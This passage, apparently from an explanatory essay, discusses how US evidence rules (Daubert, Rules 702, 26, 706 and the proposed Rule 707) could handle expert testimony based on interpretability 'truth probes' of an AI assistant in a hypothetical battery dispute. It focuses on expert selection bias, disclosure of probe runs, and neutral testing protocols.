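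Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides at random, so the lawyers could not pick experts who already agreed with them, as they can in real cases. Neal (2016) adds in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* that experts also choose whom to work for. Of 206 forensic psychologists in states with the death penalty, 18 would accept death penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and these 18 opposed the penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone.

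The allegiance effect was weaker on the second tool, Static-99, which is more standardized than the Psychopathy Checklist. This suggests that fixed rules help, although two tools are thin evidence. Asking experts to reason more carefully has had less success. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them who had hired them. Half also had to compare rival explanations in a structured table. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between sides, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement. The table did not significantly affect the ratings or this difference in emphasis.

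An expert's allegiance to one side would affect the choices made before the probe is run, such as the layer, and which validation results the expert emphasizes. The score itself is calculated, so the expert can't nudge it upwards as a clinician can.

### The reliability test

Rule 702 gives judges the most direct means of controlling this. The side that offers an expert has to show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that a judge may consider:

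- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether researchers have published it and reviewed each other's work
- its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

Truth probes do fairly well on the testing and publication factors but badly on the standards factor, because nobody enforces any standards. Pham wrote in *Semrau* that without standards a court can't adequately evaluate a particular lie detection test. Applied strictly, this reasoning would exclude every probe, even one from an expert who ran a thousand specifications and reported them all. A judge could instead ask whether the expert followed a written protocol fixed before seeing the result. The standards factor would then help limit selective probing, even before the whole field agrees on standards.

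Dellefave (2026), a lawyer who summarizes the AI chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US judges, advises asking whether error rates come from the population at issue or from an idealized laboratory database. For the battery sentence, the relevant population is negated statements in shop conversations. If the expert tried 20 probes before choosing one, the judge needs the error rate of the whole search as well as that of the chosen probe.

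Another factor Pham mentions that bears on selection is whether the expert's opinion grew out of independent research or was developed expressly for the lawsuit. This factor favors a probe published before the battery caught fire. The expert could still have picked that probe from several published ones, so the judge would need to know how the others classified the sentence.

Rule 702 is weaker against an expert who selects among good methods. Suppose six of an expert's 40 probes favour the client. A judge who sees only one of those six has no obvious reason to exclude it if its AUROC is good. US courts treat exclusion as the exception and rely on cross-examination to expose weak evidence, but a lawyer can't ask about the 34 probes that didn't favour the client without knowing they exist.

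### Disclosing every run

In US federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a hired expert who will testify to submit a report giving their opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data they considered. The rule protects drafts of the report and most communications between the expert and the lawyer from disclosure, but the committee that added these protections in 2010 explained that they do not cover the expert's testing of material in the case or notes of that testing. The customer's lawyer could therefore ask the company's expert under oath how many probes they ran on the battery sentence, and demand the results.

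The larger gap concerns consulting experts, whom a lawyer hires to help prepare the case but never calls as witnesses. The other side can normally learn what a consultant knows or thinks only in exceptional circumstances, where it has no practical way to get the same information elsewhere. This allows the following sequence:

1. The company's lawyer hires a consultant, who runs 11,520 specifications on the battery sentence and finds 115 that classify it as true.
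2. The lawyer suggests one of the 115 to a second expert, without mentioning the others.
3. The second expert runs that one probe, gets "represented as true", and testifies truthfully to having run nothing else.

The lawyer could also hire five experts, let each choose a probe independently, and call only the one whose result most helps the case. If each had a 20% chance of getting "represented as true", and their errors were independent, at least one would get it 67% of the time. This could happen even if all five were honest and had preregistered their plans.

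The customer's lawyer can ask where the choice of layer 7 came from, because Rule 26 doesn't protect assumptions that a lawyer supplied and the expert relied on. If the company's expert can't justify the choice, the judge could decide that the company hasn't shown that the expert's method is reliable. The customer's own expert can also respond with a multiverse analysis if they have access to the model.

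Access to the model will often be the hard part. Dellefave expects opponents of AI evidence to demand the algorithm and training data, and developers to object that these are trade secrets. Judges can seal records or issue protective orders that limit who sees the material and for what purpose. An order in the battery case could let the customer's expert use the model on a secured computer that logs every run. A fair order would require the company's expert to use the same computer, because logging only the customer's runs would reveal all of the customer's failed probes to the company while keeping the company's own private.

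### Experts without a side

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert, who must report the findings to both parties and answer questions from both. In a civil case, the judge decides how the parties share the cost. This removes the pressure to favor the side that hired the expert, but a neutral expert still has to choose a layer, a token rule and a threshold. The 70 brain-imaging teams who disagreed about the same scans were not working for opposing clients. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) likewise separates allegiance from ordinary differences between evaluators. A jury might also give the appointed expert's single verdict more weight than it deserves because the expert is neutral. The court should therefore ask for the full set of specifications and the modal share, or for a verdict under a protocol fixed in advance.

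A blinded expert doesn't know which side is paying. An intermediary could take the instructions from the company's lawyer, remove anything that identifies the client, and pass on a neutral question about whether the model represented the statement as false. The expert could easily guess which verdict each side would prefer, but wouldn't know which side had hired them. Since the experts in Murrie and colleagues' study differed only in whom they thought they were working for, blinding should remove much of the effect the study found.

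Even if the expert is blinded, a lawyer could commission five reports and use only one. The intermediary would therefore have to keep a register of every report and release the whole register if any report reaches the court.

### Joint testing and the developer's head start

Pham cites earlier cases in which judges gave little weight to polygraph tests that one side had arranged privately. The defendant risked nothing in those tests, because a failed one would never have come to light. Laken testified that the same was true of Semrau's scans. When both sides agree to a test in advance and accept that the court will see the result, each takes a risk. An agreed protocol with validation gates, like the one set out for the battery dispute, would therefore limit the expert's choices and also answer the Rule 403 complaint about one-sided testing.

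A neutral laboratory could hold the model and the chat log, run the protocol, and send the result to both sides at the same time. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for decisions about whether to deploy AI systems, with independent evaluators who work under criteria declared beforehand and report disagreements instead of averaging them away. The paper is not about lawsuits, but a laboratory that followed its advice would report any disagreement between two good probes.

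However, the company may already know which verdict each specification gives. If it built the closed model that the assistant runs on, it can run every specification on the battery sentence before the customer has found a lawyer. It can then negotiate for layer 14 and against layer 16, with sound technical arguments for both positions, knowing that layer 14 gives "represented as true". If none of the specifications under negotiation would give that verdict, it can argue that probes are too unreliable for any court to use.

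Several measures would reduce this advantage:

- **A sworn account.** Each side lists every run on the disputed conversation before negotiations begin, including runs by employees and consultants. The company would probably claim legal protection for some of them.
- **An older protocol.** If the laboratory uses a protocol that predates the dispute, the company has nothing to negotiate.
- **New training statements.** The laboratory writes its own after the parties have agreed on everything else. This makes the score harder to predict, but probes trained on similar statements may give similar scores.
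- **A draw.** The laboratory picks one specification at random from the agreed list. If 250 of 870 classify the sentence as true, the company's chance of that verdict is 29% however much it has tested.

Running the whole list would be more informative than drawing from it, but either way the company could use its private results to argue about what belongs on the list. With an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, both sides can test privately. That is fairer to the customer, but it means both sides can know the results beforehand.

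### Where the rules stand

US rulemakers have considered a separate rule for AI evidence and put it on hold. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding those requirements by leaving the expert out, according to the National Law Review. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), and the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, thought it was too broad.

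In May 2026 the federal evidence rules committee recommended no action "at this time" on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive its public comment period (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). That is true of the published text, but the committee has revised the rule and has not formally abandoned it. In May, Bloomberg Law estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). In Canada, Ontario is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have a text in November 2026 (Wilbur,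 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

The delay hardly affects the two battery experts. Bellin points out that the existing rules require testifying experts to show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. A truth probe is such a tool, so an expert who presents its verdict must satisfy Rule 702 whether or not Rule 707 takes effect. Neither Bellin's abstract nor Dellefave mentions a case in which a party has offered a truth probe's verdict.

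Rule 707 would matter more if no expert testified. Suppose the company had been running a probe on all of its assistant's replies, and the log labels the battery sentence "represented as false". The customer's lawyer might ask an employee to read out the log. In one respect this is better evidence than either expert's probe, because the company chose the layer and threshold before the dispute and could not have fitted them to this sentence. But the employee might know nothing about the probe's error rate on negated statements, and Bellin argues that current rules contain a gap when non-experts testify about AI output. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, and Bellin would fill the gap by extending it to statements by AI. Whether a probe's score would count as a statement by AI is unclear, since a classifier computes it from the assistant's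 activations and not from anything the assistant wrote.
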